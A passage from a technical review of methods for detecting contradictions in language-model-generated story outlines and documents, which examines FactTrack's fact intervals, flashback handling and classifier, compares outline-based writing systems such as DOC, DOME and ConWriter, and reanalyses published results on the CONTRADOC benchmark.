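| Neither | [5/9, ∞) | (4/9, 8/9] | Yes |

If the splitter misses the return completely, FactTrack raises a false alarm about a consistent story. Either of the two facts is enough to prevent this, since each makes one of the inequalities false. But because one fact is enough, a single wrong fact can hide a real contradiction. Suppose that Eva never comes back, but in event 7 she remembers an afternoon in the store. If the splitter turns the memory into the post-fact "Eva is in the store", FactTrack no longer flags the contradiction.

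The example also assumes that a state lasts until some event ends it. Strictly speaking, a story in which Eva leaves the store and is there again four events later is consistent, because she could have returned without the narrator mentioning it, and stories often leave such things out. *When Stories Evolve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a more careful rule for judging simulated stories. A step contradicts an earlier one only if the two facts apply to the same time and the text neither shows nor clearly implies a change that would reconcile them. A reader will take Eva's return as implied if event 9 takes place a week later, but not if it takes place a minute later and she was on a train. Applying this rule takes judgement as well as a comparison of intervals. Chen and colleagues leave it to a majority vote of language models, which agreed with human labels in 85.7% of cases.

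How long a state should last by default depends on what it is, since a death such as Edith Vance's is permanent and a smile fades within minutes. In one of FactTrack's published failures, the owner of a pet called Whiskers laughs with it over old photographs, then tearfully says goodbye to it in a much later event. The classifier gave the two moods a contradiction score of 0.85. Because no event in the outline had ended the laughter, FactTrack treated it as still going on.

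### Flashbacks

FactTrack places events on the timeline in the order the story tells them. If event 9 is a flashback to the morning before Eva left, the pre-fact "Eva is in the store" is true of that morning, but FactTrack dates it to 8/9 and flags it as a contradiction. A flashback can also hide a contradiction. If event 7 is the flashback and shows Eva entering the store that morning, its post-fact makes FactTrack stop recording her as absent, so an impossible appearance in event 9 goes unreported. FactTrack leaves stories told out of chronological order to future work.

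Stories told out of chronological order are common enough to matter. In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) wrote 360 short narratives and labelled the time relation between every pair of events in each. Where one event clearly came before the other, the events appeared in reverse order in 23.9% of cases. Only 90 narratives were fully linear. The collection deliberately includes literary pieces with flashbacks, so outlines by language models may well be more linear.

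One remedy is to have a language model first work out the order in which the events happened. Sakhawat and colleagues tested five models on this task, giving each the narrative and a list of its events. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did best. On pairs in which one event came before the other, it was right in 91% to 92% of the cases it answered when the narration, the list or both gave the correct order. When both presented the later event first, as in a typical flashback, its accuracy fell to 74%. The models almost never recognised events that partly overlap in time. FactTrack cannot represent such events, because its formula gives neighbouring events separate stretches of time.

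Checking the reconstructed timeline for consistency would not reveal most of these errors. DeepSeek's model contradicted itself in only 0.3% of pairs when it gave the relation between two events in both directions, yet a quarter of its answers were wrong. If a checker took its intervals from this timeline, the first sign of the problem would be false alarms.

*KnowMe-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from autobiographical narratives, handles flashbacks with a stack, a list where a program adds and removes items only at the top. The system adds an item when the narrator starts recalling a memory and removes it when the narrator returns to the present, which also works for a memory inside a memory. It moves the remembered event back to its own time but leaves the act of remembering in the present. For Eva, the afternoon in the store would move to before event 5, while "Eva remembers the store"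 would stay in event 7 and not change her location.

### How well the classifier works

All of these steps rely on a classifier that gives each pair of facts a contradiction score from 0 to 1. It is a DeBERTa model that the researchers trained further on facts from story outlines. They drew 856,748 pairs of facts from 50 outlines. GPT-4 labelled 18,702 of these, most of which the researchers had chosen because earlier versions of the classifier had scored them as likely contradictions. From these labels they estimate that 2.98% of all the pairs are contradictory.

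The threshold was set at 0.2359 so that the classifier flags about 3% of pairs. On test pairs labelled by GPT-4, precision and recall were both 60%. The two are equal whenever the classifier flags as many pairs as there are contradictions, because the number of false alarms then equals the number of missed contradictions. The test pairs came from the 10% that the classifier ranked highest, so the recall figure may not account for contradictions ranked lower.

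Each outline has about 17,000 pairs of facts, so about 510 of them contradict each other if one ignores time. The researchers estimate that an outline contains only 3 to 5 true contradictions. Even though one contradiction can show up in several pairs, nearly all of the 510 must be ordinary changes, like Eva's departure, that the intervals should explain.

The classifier also makes mistakes of its own. If it flags 3% of pairs with a precision of 60%, it wrongly flags about 1.2% of compatible pairs. This is about 60 times the 0.02% rate at which half the alarms were correct in the earlier example with 200 facts. FactTrack makes fewer comparisons by skipping pairs whose embeddings have a similarity of 0.5 or less, and the condition on the intervals removes many of the remaining pairs.

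Updating an interval requires a score of 0.8, while flagging a contradiction requires only 0.2359. The researchers reason that missing an update does less harm than missing a contradiction. But a missed update causes a false alarm in Eva's story. Suppose the facts from event 7 place her "outside" beforehand and "behind the counter" afterwards. If the classifier scored these facts at 0.5 against the facts about the store, they would be flagged as contradictions but would not update any intervals. The alarm about event 9 would remain, even though the splitter had found her return.

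### The outline experiment

The researchers tested FactTrack on 90 outlines that LLaMA2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, had written from short story ideas. Each outline is about 2,500 words long and has 39 events, made up of 3 main events, 9 sub-events and 27 events below those. The task was to find pairs of events that contradict each other. The main comparison was between FactTrack, with GPT-4 splitting the events into facts, and GPT-4 reading the whole outline and listing the contradictions itself.

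With no correct answers to compare against, the researchers had GPT-4 score the flagged pairs from 1 to 5. It did this once with only the two events in view and once with the whole outline:

| Method | Score from the two events | Score with the whole outline |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of events | 1.419 | 1.620 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat judging two events at a time | 1.452 | 1.640 |
| FactTrack with LLaMA2-7B-Chat, random 500 flags | 1.836 | 2.046 |
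| GPT-4 reading the whole outline | 2.355 | 2.859 |
| FactTrack with LLaMA2-7B-Chat, top 300 flags | 2.393 | 2.777 |
| FactTrack with GPT-4, top 300 flags | 2.599 | 3.133 |

FactTrack with GPT-4 has the highest scores, and FactTrack with the small model roughly matches GPT-4 reading the whole outline. However, this compares FactTrack's top flags with everything the whole-outline check reported. FactTrack with GPT-4 flagged 8,883 pairs, and the researchers kept the 300 with the highest classifier scores. The whole-outline check reported 298 pairs and gave no scores to rank them by. With the small model, FactTrack scored 2.393 on its top 300 flags but 1.836 on a random sample of its flags, well below the whole-outline check.

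The researchers also roughly estimate precision and recall. They count scores of 4 and 5 as real contradictions and assume that each of the 90 outlines contains five, for a total of 450. By this estimate, FactTrack with GPT-4 has a precision of 0.410 and a recall of 0.273, compared with 0.154 and 0.102 for the whole-outline check. With 300 flags, recall could not exceed 0.67 even if every flag were correct.

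These figures probably overstate FactTrack's lead, because they seem to mix the two kinds of score. The breakdown behind FactTrack's 0.410 averages 3.133, which is its score with the whole outline in view, while the 0.154 comes from scores based on the two events alone. Comparing like with like gives a precision of 27% against 16% for the two events alone and 41% against 27% with the outline. FactTrack still comes out ahead. (The whole-outline check's breakdowns average 2.17 and 2.47, lower than its published scores, so none of these comparisons is exact.)

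### What the scores measure

GPT-4 gives a single score for both redundancy and factual inconsistency, so an outline that repeats an event can score as high as one that contradicts itself. In a random sample of 408 event pairs, 3.7% scored 4 or 5 when GPT-4 was given only the two events. At that rate, an outline would have about 27 such pairs, several times the estimated 3 to 5 clear contradictions. Redundancy probably explains much of the difference.

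The two problems are hard to separate in this material. In one published example, Dr Rodriguez discovers that a building's energy field gives the townspeople vivid dreams, then discovers this again in a later event. A reader would call this repetition, but FactTrack finds a contradiction because the later event has a pre-fact stating that people have lived near the building for years without trouble. The outline never states this. The model that split the event inferred it from the word "discovers", and the prompt required it to present facts as assertions, not speculation. Pre-facts often have to be inferred this way, since a story seldom describes the situation that an event is about to change, but this conflicts with the rule that a splitter must add nothing to the text.

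No human judgements support the scores. The researchers first hired annotators online and paid them 15 dollars an hour, allowing 30 minutes for each outline. Some annotators struggled with the format, half an hour was too short to find every contradiction, and a few used GPT-4 to do the work. The researchers concluded that reliable human labels would cost too much, and when they inspected the answers, they found GPT-4's better than the annotators'. They therefore used GPT-4 to label the classifier's training data, to serve as the main baseline and to produce the final scores. If GPT-4 tends to flag contradictions where people would not, the classifier has learned to do the same and scores higher for it.

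The ablations, in which the researchers remove or replace one part of the system at a time, give little evidence that validity intervals help. Without the steps that determine and update the intervals, every fact keeps its default interval, and the scores fall from 2.412 to 2.380 and from 2.386 to 2.364. The researchers call fact tracking critical to performance, but these drops of 0.02 to 0.03 are much smaller than the margins of error for their main results, which range from 0.07 to 0.16. Replacing the classifier with GPT-4, prompted with a few examples, raises the scores by more, from 1.836 to 2.212 and from 2.046 to 2.216.

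Tracking may matter so little here because default intervals already handle any change that happens only once. If Eva leaves in event 5 and stays away, the pre-fact that she was in the store ends at 4/9, and no later event conflicts with it. Tracking helps only when a state changes and then changes back, as when Eva returns. Such cases may be rare in short outlines but are much more common in novels. Texts in which people repeatedly come and go, or quarrel and make up, would be a better test of the intervals.

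The number of flags is a more practical concern. FactTrack with the small model flagged 4,589 event pairs, or about 51 per outline. If it found all 3 to 5 clear contradictions in an outline, they would make up 6% to 10% of its flags. The researchers also expect several dozen partial contradictions per outline, and counting these would make the share of correct flags much higher. But when GPT-4 scored 500 of the flagged pairs, seeing only the two events in each, 87% got only 1 or 2. An editor would have to read about 50 pairs of events for a 2,500-word outline, which is probably more work than reading the outline.

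FactTrack can also be applied to full documents by treating each sentence as an event, and it reached an F1 of 57% on those in *CONTRADOC*. Both models in the outline experiment date from 2023, so a current model would probably split events and judge pairs far better.

### Later systems that track story state

Most of the later work uses a record of the story's state to help a model write or remember, and much of it is simpler than FactTrack. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) present a system called DOME in *Generating Long-form Story Using Dynamic Hierarchical Outlining with Memory-Enhancement*. It stores each fact as a subject, an action, an object and a chapter number. To measure consistency, they group facts that might conflict and have a language model judge each group in chronological order. DOME doesn't record the interval during which a fact holds, so if Eva is in the store in chapter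 3 and elsewhere in chapter 5, the model has to decide whether that is a change or a mistake.

Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, keep a ledger of current facts for interactive stories based on 100 films. After each turn, a language model checks the narrator's reply against the ledger. If it finds no conflict, it adds the new facts and marks outdated ones as negated, which keeps them on record but excludes them from later checks. So a change that the narrator describes updates the ledger, but a character walking through a locked door causes a conflict. A single conflict ends the story, so a false alarm rate of 1% per turn would end about 18% of faultless stories within 20 turns. Ma and colleagues therefore require a second check to confirm each conflict. Depending on the narrator model, conflicts ended between 40% and 68% of the stories. These rates are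 high partly because another model played the hero and tried to cause trouble.

*Narrative World Model* (Saifullah, Kornmaier and colleagues, 2026) also uses validity intervals, recording the chapters over which each fact holds. If a writer asks where an object is as of chapter 12, the system returns the latest location that is still valid, even if the last mention was in chapter 3. It also stores the order of events separately from the order in which readers learn of them, which FactTrack would need to do to handle flashbacks. On 176 questions that required evidence from at least two chapters, the system answered 89.8% correctly, compared with 57.4% for Graphiti, a general memory system that also records when facts are true. Graphiti's evidence often lacked the relevant fact, such as who knew a secret and since when. By design, the questions favour the kinds of information that the new system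 stores.

Accuracy depended heavily on how the system gave the record to the model. It was only 35.8% when the system supplied the stored state without selecting what was relevant to the question. Most of the missing facts were in the record, but the evidence reached its length limit before including them. A checker that gives a judge everything it has stored about a novel could have the same problem.

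Extraction remains the weak point. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes a memory for AI agents that replaces outdated facts with new ones. About 97% of replacements succeeded on sentences built from templates. On messier text, extraction success dropped to about 44%, although the researchers consider that benchmark flawed. They conclude that extraction limits the method, not the rule for replacing facts. In Eva's story, an extraction failure would be the splitter missing her return. Results on simple texts are therefore a poor guide to novels. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) reports that small models follow objects from place to place better than people do, but its stories come from templates with 6 names, 12 objects and 4 locations.

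Some of the best evidence that tracking prevents contradictions comes from systems that write stories rather than check them. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026), a model updates three lists after every chapter: the current state of each character, past events, and promises to the reader that are still unfulfilled. In 20,000-word stories, a language model acting as judge found 8.35 contradictions per 10,000 words with the lists and 9.40 without them, even though the writing model looked up earlier chapters far more often when it had no lists. A method that rewrote a plain summary after each chapter had 10.92. At 100,000 words, the full system had 7.24 against 11.82 for the summary method with one writing model, and 7.22 against 9.37 with another.

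Keeping a record of the story's state does not guarantee consistency, however. Wang and colleagues report that DOME's memory reduced conflicts by 88% by their own measure. But when Wan and Chen ran DOME on 20 story ideas, its stories had 16.8 contradictions per 10,000 words, compared with 9.3 when the same model wrote each story in a single call. DOME also needed about 3,500 model calls per story. In simulations by Chen and colleagues covering 12 models and 6,048 stories, adding a planning step or a structured memory did not reliably reduce contradictions either.

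## Checking the outline before the text is written

A contradiction in a finished story takes a lot of work to repair, because somebody has to rewrite at least one scene and then check everything that depended on it. Many writing systems produce an outline first, so a checker can look for contradictions before there is any prose to rewrite. This helps only if the contradictions in the story come from the outline. Whether they do depends on how much the outline specifies and how closely the prose follows it.

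### From a premise to a tree of events

*Re3* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2022) generated stories from an outline. It gave GPT-3 a short premise and had it add a setting, up to three characters and an outline of three points. GPT-3 then wrote four passages for each point, from a prompt containing the relevant characters, a summary of earlier events, the current outline point and the previous passage. Two small models ranked alternative versions of each passage by how well they fitted the story and the outline, and a last step edited the top-ranked version. The stories were 2,000 to 2,500 words long.

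Three points are too few for a longer story, so *DOC* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2022) expands the outline into a tree. A model writes all the main events first, then the sub-events of each, then a third level. A filter discards candidate events that repeat other branches, and a classifier trained to spot events in the wrong order helps choose among the rest. The model then writes a passage for each event that has no sub-events, while a small controller model raises the probability of words that fit that event. DOC's stories averaged about 3,500 words. In side-by-side comparisons, annotators judged 67.6% of its passages coherent, compared with 45.1% for Re3. None of these steps checks for contradictions, although the classifier may prevent some by helping to keep events in order.

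### What Re3's editing step checked

Re3 looked for contradictions in the prose rather than the outline, and only in characters' attributes, such as age, occupation and relationships. It was limited to attributes because comparing every pair of statements produced too many false alarms. After each passage, GPT-3 listed facts about each character and turned them into attributes with values, such as "occupation: teacher". A small classifier compared each new value with the stored value of the same attribute. If the two conflicted, the system turned the contradicted fact into an instruction for GPT-3's editing tool.

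To test the detector, Yang and colleagues made 50 pairs of contradictory character descriptions and generated a story for each description. They matched each description with both stories from its pair, which gave 200 cases, half of them contradictory. They then measured the chance that a checker scores a random contradictory case higher than a random consistent one. Guessing would give 50%. Comparing every sentence of the description with every sentence of the story reached 52.8%. Comparing each story sentence only with the most relevant sentence of the description reached 61.0%, and the attribute method reached 68.4%.

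Choosing what to compare therefore helped, but not enough to make the editing step useful. In full stories, the step raised false alarms when a character's attributes changed for good reason, and the editing tool sometimes made unrequested changes. Annotators judged 57.3% of stories coherent with the editing step and 60.3% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. DOC left the step out. Current models would do better at both detecting and editing, but they still have to handle attributes that change over time.

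### The case for checking the outline, and its weak points

*FACTTRACK* argues for resolving contradictions high in the plan, before they affect the text. The full argument has four premises:

1. An outline contains fewer facts than the text, so there are fewer pairs to check.
2. The text below an event copies any error in it.
3. Rewriting an event costs a line or two, while rewriting the prose can cost a chapter.
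4. The tree puts the events in order, so a checker can work out when each fact should hold.

The first premise saves a lot of work. FactTrack's outlines have 39 events in about 86 sentences. At 4.4 facts per sentence, that makes about 380 facts and 72,000 pairs. A 10,000-word draft with 20 words per sentence would have 2,200 facts and 2.4 million pairs, about 34 times as many. A judge that wrongly flags 0.02% of compatible pairs would raise about 14 false alarms on the outline and 484 on the draft. At the speed Sami and colleagues reported for GPT-5.1, the outline would take about three hours and the draft more than four days. (FactTrack's own splitter extracts fewer facts per sentence, so it has only about 17,000 pairs per outline.)

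But an outline leaves out most of the facts in the finished text. Few outlines mention a character's eye colour or the price of a horse, and checking an outline would not have caught the conflict over Dr Watson's wound. Such details account for many of the errors in generated stories. On the benchmark that Li, Guo and colleagues built, 57% of the errors in stories by DOME, which also writes from an outline, concerned factual details such as appearance, names and quantities.

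The second premise is true of errors high in the tree. In one of FactTrack's outlines, a main event has 12 events below it and covers about 3,300 words of a 10,000-word draft. Yang and colleagues saw occasional errors in DOC's outlines cascade through the drafts. However, few of the conflicts that FactTrack flags are that high up. With the small LLaMA model as the splitter, about 1% of the flagged pairs consisted of two main events, while about half consisted of two events at the lowest level. But there are far fewer pairs of main events, and FactTrack flagged 19% of them, compared with 7% of pairs at the lowest level. With GPT-4 as the splitter, the rates were almost equal, at 16% and 15%.

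Some conflicts also come from how the researchers generated these outlines. When DOC adds an event, its prompt includes all the events above the new one and their sub-events. FactTrack's prompt included only the direct parent, so the model expanded the third main event without seeing what it had written under the first. Giving the model the rest of the outline might prevent some contradictions with less work than finding them later.

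Prose also departs from its outline. For each leaf in DOC's outlines, an annotator checked whether the event occurred in the matching passage or the ones just before and after it. It did in 58.5% of cases with DOC's controller and 37.8% without it. A contradiction in the outline may therefore never reach the story, and the story can contradict itself even if the outline is consistent. In one of Re3's outlines, Shannon travels to the 19th century and falls in love with a man named Jaxon. The draft first has her friend Hannah accept Jaxon's proposal after more than a year of dating, then makes him Shannon's love interest, as planned. The researchers present this as the system correcting itself, but returning to the outline also creates the contradiction. Models from 2026 probably follow outlines much more closely than GPT-3 did.

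A leaf corresponds to about 370 words of a 10,000-word draft, so correcting its one line before the text is written saves rewriting a scene. A main event is easy to change only until the model expands it. After that, the 12 events below it may no longer fit. The checker should therefore run on each level before the model expands it, which is possible because both DOC and FactTrack finish one level before starting the next.

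Apart from the problem with flashbacks, the order of events is useful for checking the outline itself, but it is a less reliable guide to the prose. DOC includes the next outline event in the prompt to make transitions smoother, but the researchers had found in earlier trials with Re3 that this can lead the model to narrate that event too soon. A checker that took its dates from the outline would then place some facts too late.

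A tree also repeats itself by design. In the first main event of one of DOC's outlines, Jenna Adams meets Brian Johnson and feels immediately drawn to him, and in its first sub-event she meets him and feels an instant connection. A checker that treated these as successive events would conclude that Jenna meets Brian twice. DOC's filter therefore allows an event to repeat the events above it, and FactTrack's condition on the intervals prevents it from flagging an event against those above it. Repetition across branches is harder to handle. In another outline, events 2.1.3 and 2.3 both have Jack and Sarah look for a safe haven and realise that it is not as secure as they thought. FactTrack flagged the pair because Jack and Sarah have found a new hiding place in one fact and are still looking for one in the other. The researchers count this flag as a mistake, although an author would probably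 want to know that the outline tells the same event twice.

### Detecting, rewriting and resampling

FactTrack can also run while a model is still writing the outline. If a new event passes the check, it joins the outline. Otherwise, the model receives the event and the conflicting facts and rewrites the event to fit them, keeping as much of the original as possible.

FactTrack found a conflict in an outline about a contest. In event 2.3.1, the contestant completes the final challenge and wins. In event 2.3.2, the contestant gets stuck in the final challenge and asks a mentor for help. The model could resolve this by having the winner thank the mentor for earlier advice. It could also have the judges annul the result and make the contestant repeat the challenge. Annulling the result would remove the original conflict but might create a new one with a main event in which the contestant celebrates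 the victory. A prompt that lists only the conflicting facts leaves out that main event, so every rewrite has to go through the whole check again.

The loop also needs a stopping rule, because no rewrite can satisfy a checker that is wrong. FactTrack offers two:

- Rewrite the event up to five times, then ignore the conflict and move on.
- Generate a new event up to ten times, then rewrite the whole outline.

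The first rule always finishes, but it lets through the contradictions that are hardest to fix. It also wastes effort on false alarms, since a rewrite that keeps most of the event will often trigger the same one again. The second rule depends heavily on how often an event passes the check. If half of all new events pass and the attempts are independent, all ten attempts fail for about one event in 1,000. If only a fifth pass, all ten fail for 11% of events, and nearly every outline of 39 events would have to start again.

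FactTrack's usual threshold is probably too low for a loop that rewrites every flagged event. With GPT-4 as the splitter, it flagged about 99 pairs of events per outline, or 2.5 for every event. Unless these flags were concentrated on a few events, most events would need a rewrite. A higher threshold would reduce the rewriting but miss more real conflicts. The researchers report from reading examples that rewriting improves factual consistency, but they measured only detection. They did not turn the corrected outlines into stories, so their results do not show that checking the outline makes the final text more consistent.

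### DOME, an outline that changes during writing

DOC completes its outline before writing any prose, so the plan cannot adapt when the prose departs from it. DOME, the system by Wang and colleagues, plans only the main parts in advance. Given a setting, characters and a storyline, a language model writes a rough outline in five parts: exposition, rising action, climax, falling action and resolution. The model then expands one part at a time into three chapter outlines, based on the earlier chapters, and writes those chapters before planning the next part in detail. If a character unexpectedly dies in chapter 4, the plan for chapter 7 can account for the death.

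DOME gets the information about earlier chapters from a temporal knowledge graph, which stores facts with their chapter numbers. After writing each chapter, the model adds entries such as (Lily, discovers, ancient diary). Before planning or writing anything new, DOME looks up entries about the same people and things. The model gives each entry up to five points, one each for a matching subject, object, action and event, and one for being potentially useful. The highest-scoring entries go into the prompt. DOME instructs the model to leave out modifiers when extracting entries, so the graph can easily lose conditions and words like "only".

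DOME never tests a new chapter against this memory. It relies on the model to use the facts in its prompt, and the researchers measure contradictions only after the story is finished:

conflict rate = m / N × 100%

N is the number of entries in the graph, and m is the number of entries in conflict. Entries that share, for example, a subject and an action form a group. The language model first describes each group in one sentence, then judges its entries together.

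The describing step can hide contradictions. In one example from the prompt, Lily loves Jane in chapter 1 and hates her in chapter 2, and the sample answer is that she "grows to hate" her. If the story never shows this change, the judge receives a description in which the conflict is already resolved. The judging prompt is also confusing, because the question is whether the description is reasonable, but the answer "Y" means that there is a conflict.

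The researchers generated stories from 20 premises, with Qwen1.5-72B as DOME's language model:

| System | Average words | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-72B alone | 496 | 0.66% |
| Re3 | 3,802 | 0.77% |
| DOC | 3,905 | 1.21% |
| DOME | 7,114 | 0.56% |
| DOME without the memory | 6,511 | 4.52% |
| DOME without the changing outline | 1,472 | 0.65% |

DOME's graphs had about 405 entries per story, so a rate of 0.56% means about two conflicting entries, and the gap between DOME and Re3 is less than one entry per story. Only the memory makes a large difference, since the 4.52% rate without it would be about 18 entries. But the version without the memory could look back only two rounds of conversation with the model, a limit the researchers set to save computing costs. The comparison therefore shows that looking up old facts is better than forgetting them, but not that DOME's memory is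 better than giving the model the whole story so far, which current models can easily read.

Three graduate students also ranked the stories without knowing which system had written them. For consistency, the full system had an average rank of 1.32, compared with 2.22 without the memory and 2.46 without the changing outline. The students therefore saw a benefit from the changing outline that barely shows in the conflict rate, although the large difference in length may have influenced them. A 7,000-word story took four hours and about 200 calls to the model. In the tests by Li, Guo and colleagues, DOME had 1.03 errors per 10,000 words, compared with 0.11 for the best model writing without such a system.

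### Checking each scene during writing

ConWriter adds the check that DOME lacks. Before writing a scene, the model lists the conditions that must already hold, the changes the scene must make and the changes it must not make. The conditions and required changes resemble FactTrack's pre-facts and post-facts, except that the model sets them in advance instead of extracting them from the text. Once the model has drafted the scene, a checker compares the draft with these lists and with the record of the story so far. If the checker finds a violation, the model rewrites only the sentences involved, and the checker runs again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, ConWriter drops the scene from the record and the story. This keeps errors out of the record but could leave a gap in the plot.

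Li, Yang and colleagues tested ConWriter with three language models on 20 story prompts, requiring at least 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 words. A separate model, o4-mini, looked for consistency errors, including errors of style. The table gives the average number of errors per 10,000 words:

| Minimum length | Model alone | DOME | ConWriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 words | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 6,000 words | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
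| 12,000 words | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

These rates come from very few errors. With Qwen3.5-Plus and a minimum of 3,000 words, ConWriter's reported improvement is 79%, but the published figures imply one error with ConWriter and one without it. The rate was lower with ConWriter only because its error was in a story of about 14,000 words, while the other was in one of about 3,000. The results for the longest stories are more convincing. The averages imply about 26 errors in 60 stories by the models alone, 27 with DOME and 14 with ConWriter, even though ConWriter's stories were about a quarter longer.

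The ablations suggest that a memory without a check is not enough. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the shortest minimum length, the full ConWriter system made 0.13 errors per 10,000 words, while the model alone made 1.07. Removing the check but keeping the memory raised ConWriter's rate to 0.68, and removing the part of the memory that changes during the story raised it to 0.75. Removing the component that estimates the model's uncertainty about each sentence, which ConWriter uses to decide where to check harder, raised it to 0.55. With 20 stories per version, the differences between these three reduced versions are too small to rank the components.

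Because ConWriter checks prose, it can catch a change of eye colour that no outline would mention, before later scenes build on the mistake. However, on five of the prompts, it used 3 to 13 times as many tokens per story as the same model writing alone, depending on the model. Checking the outline takes far less computation but covers only the planned events, so the two could work together, with the outline check used for the plot and ConWriter for the details.

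A stronger model does not necessarily make the repair loop work better. With GPT-5, ConWriter reduced errors from 0.31 to 0.07 per 10,000 words at the shortest length, but it did not finish reliably at 6,000 or 12,000 words. When the checker reported many violations, GPT-5 sometimes failed to fix them, or fixed them but missed the required length. Some of these violations may have been false alarms, which rewriting could not fix.

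## Tests on documents with known contradictions

Language models counted the errors in DOME's and ConWriter's finished stories, and nobody knows how many they missed. Tests with planted contradictions avoid this problem because the researchers know where each contradiction is. Most of these tests use the *CONTRADOC* dataset.

### One planted contradiction per document

Li and colleagues built the dataset from news reports, Wikipedia articles and stories of up to roughly 1,600 words. For each document, GPT-4 chose several statements and wrote a contradictory version of each. It then rephrased these versions, because it otherwise tended to change only a few words. A program either inserted one of the rephrased sentences into the document or replaced the original statement with it, and kept only documents that still passed two automatic fluency tests. Two annotators then saw each document with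 the original statement and the new sentence highlighted, and judged whether the document contradicted itself. The researchers reviewed the disputed cases.

This produced 449 documents with one planted contradiction each. In 271 of them, the new sentence replaced the original statement, so it has to conflict with another part of the text. Suppose an article said that a woman donated her kidney to a stranger, and the edit changes the stranger to a close friend. The article contradicts itself only if other sentences make clear that she had never met the recipient. A splitter has to extract that fact too, or a pairwise check has nothing to compare the new sentence with.

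The dataset also has 442 documents without a planted contradiction. Some are unaltered originals, which Li and colleagues took to be consistent. Others are altered documents in which neither annotator saw a contradiction. A few of these are probably borderline, so flagging one is not always a serious mistake.

The eight types of contradiction are negation, numbers, content (a changed detail of an event or person), opinion, emotion, relationships, cause and effect, and facts that require outside knowledge. One document can have several types. The annotators also recorded how far apart the conflicting statements were. The statements were in the same sentence in 73 documents, up to four sentences apart in 220, and more than four apart in 155.

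### How GPT-4 and people did

GPT-4's results from 2023 depended heavily on the question. When Li and colleagues asked only whether a document contradicted itself, GPT-4 flagged 8% of the contradictory documents, and 97% of the documents it flagged did contain a contradiction. When they also asked for the evidence, it flagged 39% of the contradictory documents and quoted the planted sentence in 93% of those. In a third test, they told GPT-4 that the document contained a contradiction and asked for the five most suspicious sentences. The planted sentence was among them in 70.2% of cases, compared with 16% for a random choice. When they pointed out one of the two conflicting sentences, GPT-4 found the other 77.2% of the time.

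GPT-4 is several generations old, so these numbers are a poor guide to current models. But the gap between 8% and 70% suggests that a low score on a yes-or-no question can reflect a tendency to answer no more than an inability to find the conflict. The last test is closest to a pairwise check, since it fixes one statement and the model has to find another that conflicts with it. A pairwise check has no such hint, however. The average document here has 38 sentences, which make 703 pairs, and usually only one or a few of those pairs conflict.

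A model can also get a misleadingly high score by labeling nearly every document as contradictory. When asked to quote evidence, Llama 2 gave this label to 95% of the documents with contradictions and almost all of those without. Its F1 of 65% was higher than GPT-4's 54%, but it quoted the right sentence for only 14.5% of the contradictory documents it labeled correctly.

Li and colleagues also gave 150 documents, half of them contradictory, to human readers, with one reader per document. People found the contradiction and quoted the planted sentence in 20 of the 75 contradictory documents, while GPT-4 did so in 26. People also flagged 10 of the 75 clean documents, compared with 7 for GPT-4. These differences are small enough to be chance, but people missed most of the contradictions. Li and colleagues suggest that readers lose track of details in long documents. The annotators who verified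 the dataset had a much easier task because they saw the two statements highlighted. A checker can make an editor's task easier in the same way by showing both source sentences.

### Why distant conflicts were easier to find

Contrary to their expectation, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 located contradictions more often when the two statements were far apart. The five sentences GPT-4 picked as most suspicious included the planted one in 89.0% of documents where the statements were more than four sentences apart, in 63.2% where they were closer, and in 50.7% where the contradiction lay within a single sentence.

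The researchers think GPT-4 did better on distant contradictions because the types of contradiction were not spread evenly over the distances. GPT-4 found 87.7% of numeric contradictions and 85.1% of negations, but only 55.6% of causal contradictions and 50.0% of emotional ones. If distant contradictions are mostly numeric and near ones mostly emotional, distance will seem to help even if it has no effect. The types of contradiction also vary by document type. Emotional contradictions appear in 40% of the stories but only 5.3% of the Wikipedia articles, and GPT-4 did better on the Wikipedia articles (82.0%) than on the stories (62.4%).

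This probably explains much of the pattern, though perhaps not all of it. Even if every distant conflict were numeric, we would expect 87.7% from GPT-4's average for that type, slightly less than the 89.0% it reached. The way people recognise contradictions may also contribute. People notice a conflict between statements on different pages only if both are quite specific, such as two different ages for one person. Within a sentence or a short passage, a single word can clash with the mood, as in one example where a rescue team searches "happily" for a missing boy.

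If a judge is given two facts without their positions, the distance between them in the text makes no difference, but the type of contradiction still matters. A splitter that omits modifiers, as DOME's prompt requires, would delete "happily" and so remove the contradiction.

### FactTrack on the same documents

*FACTTRACK* reports a test on *CONTRADOC* that treats each sentence as an event and uses GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. For comparison, the researchers asked the same model directly whether each document contradicted itself. FactTrack had a precision of 52.71%, a recall of 62.81% and an F1 of 57.32%. The direct question had a higher precision, 89.29%, but its recall was only 5.57%, so its F1 was 10.48%, less than a fifth of FactTrack's.

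The number of documents behind these percentages gives a different picture. There are 449 contradictory documents, so for FactTrack

correct alarms = 0.6281 × 449 ≈ 282

all alarms = 282 / 0.5271 ≈ 535

false alarms = 535 − 282 = 253

If the researchers used all 442 clean documents, FactTrack flagged 57% of them. The same calculation for the direct question gives 25 correct alarms and 3 false ones:

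| Method | Contradictory documents flagged | Clean documents flagged | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 25 of 449 | 3 of 442 | 10.5% | 52.1% |
| FactTrack | 282 of 449 | 253 of 442 | 57.3% | 52.9% |
| Answering yes every time | 449 of 449 | 442 of 442 | 67.0% | 50.4% |

FactTrack classified only seven more of the 891 documents correctly than the direct question did. Its F1 is much higher because F1 does not count documents correctly judged free of contradictions. A program that labeled every document contradictory would have a higher F1 than either method.

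FactTrack flagged 63% of the contradictory documents and 57% of the clean ones. The 95% interval for the difference is about −1 to 12 percentage points, so the flags may be unrelated to the planted contradictions. Asking a model directly whether a document contradicted itself missed 94% of the contradictions, but the few yes answers were correct much more often than chance would predict.

The recall of 63% also overstates how many planted contradictions FactTrack found. A yes counts as correct even if the flagged pair has nothing to do with the planted sentence. Suppose that false alarms are equally common in both kinds of document and independent of the planted contradiction. If FactTrack detects the planted contradiction itself with probability d, then

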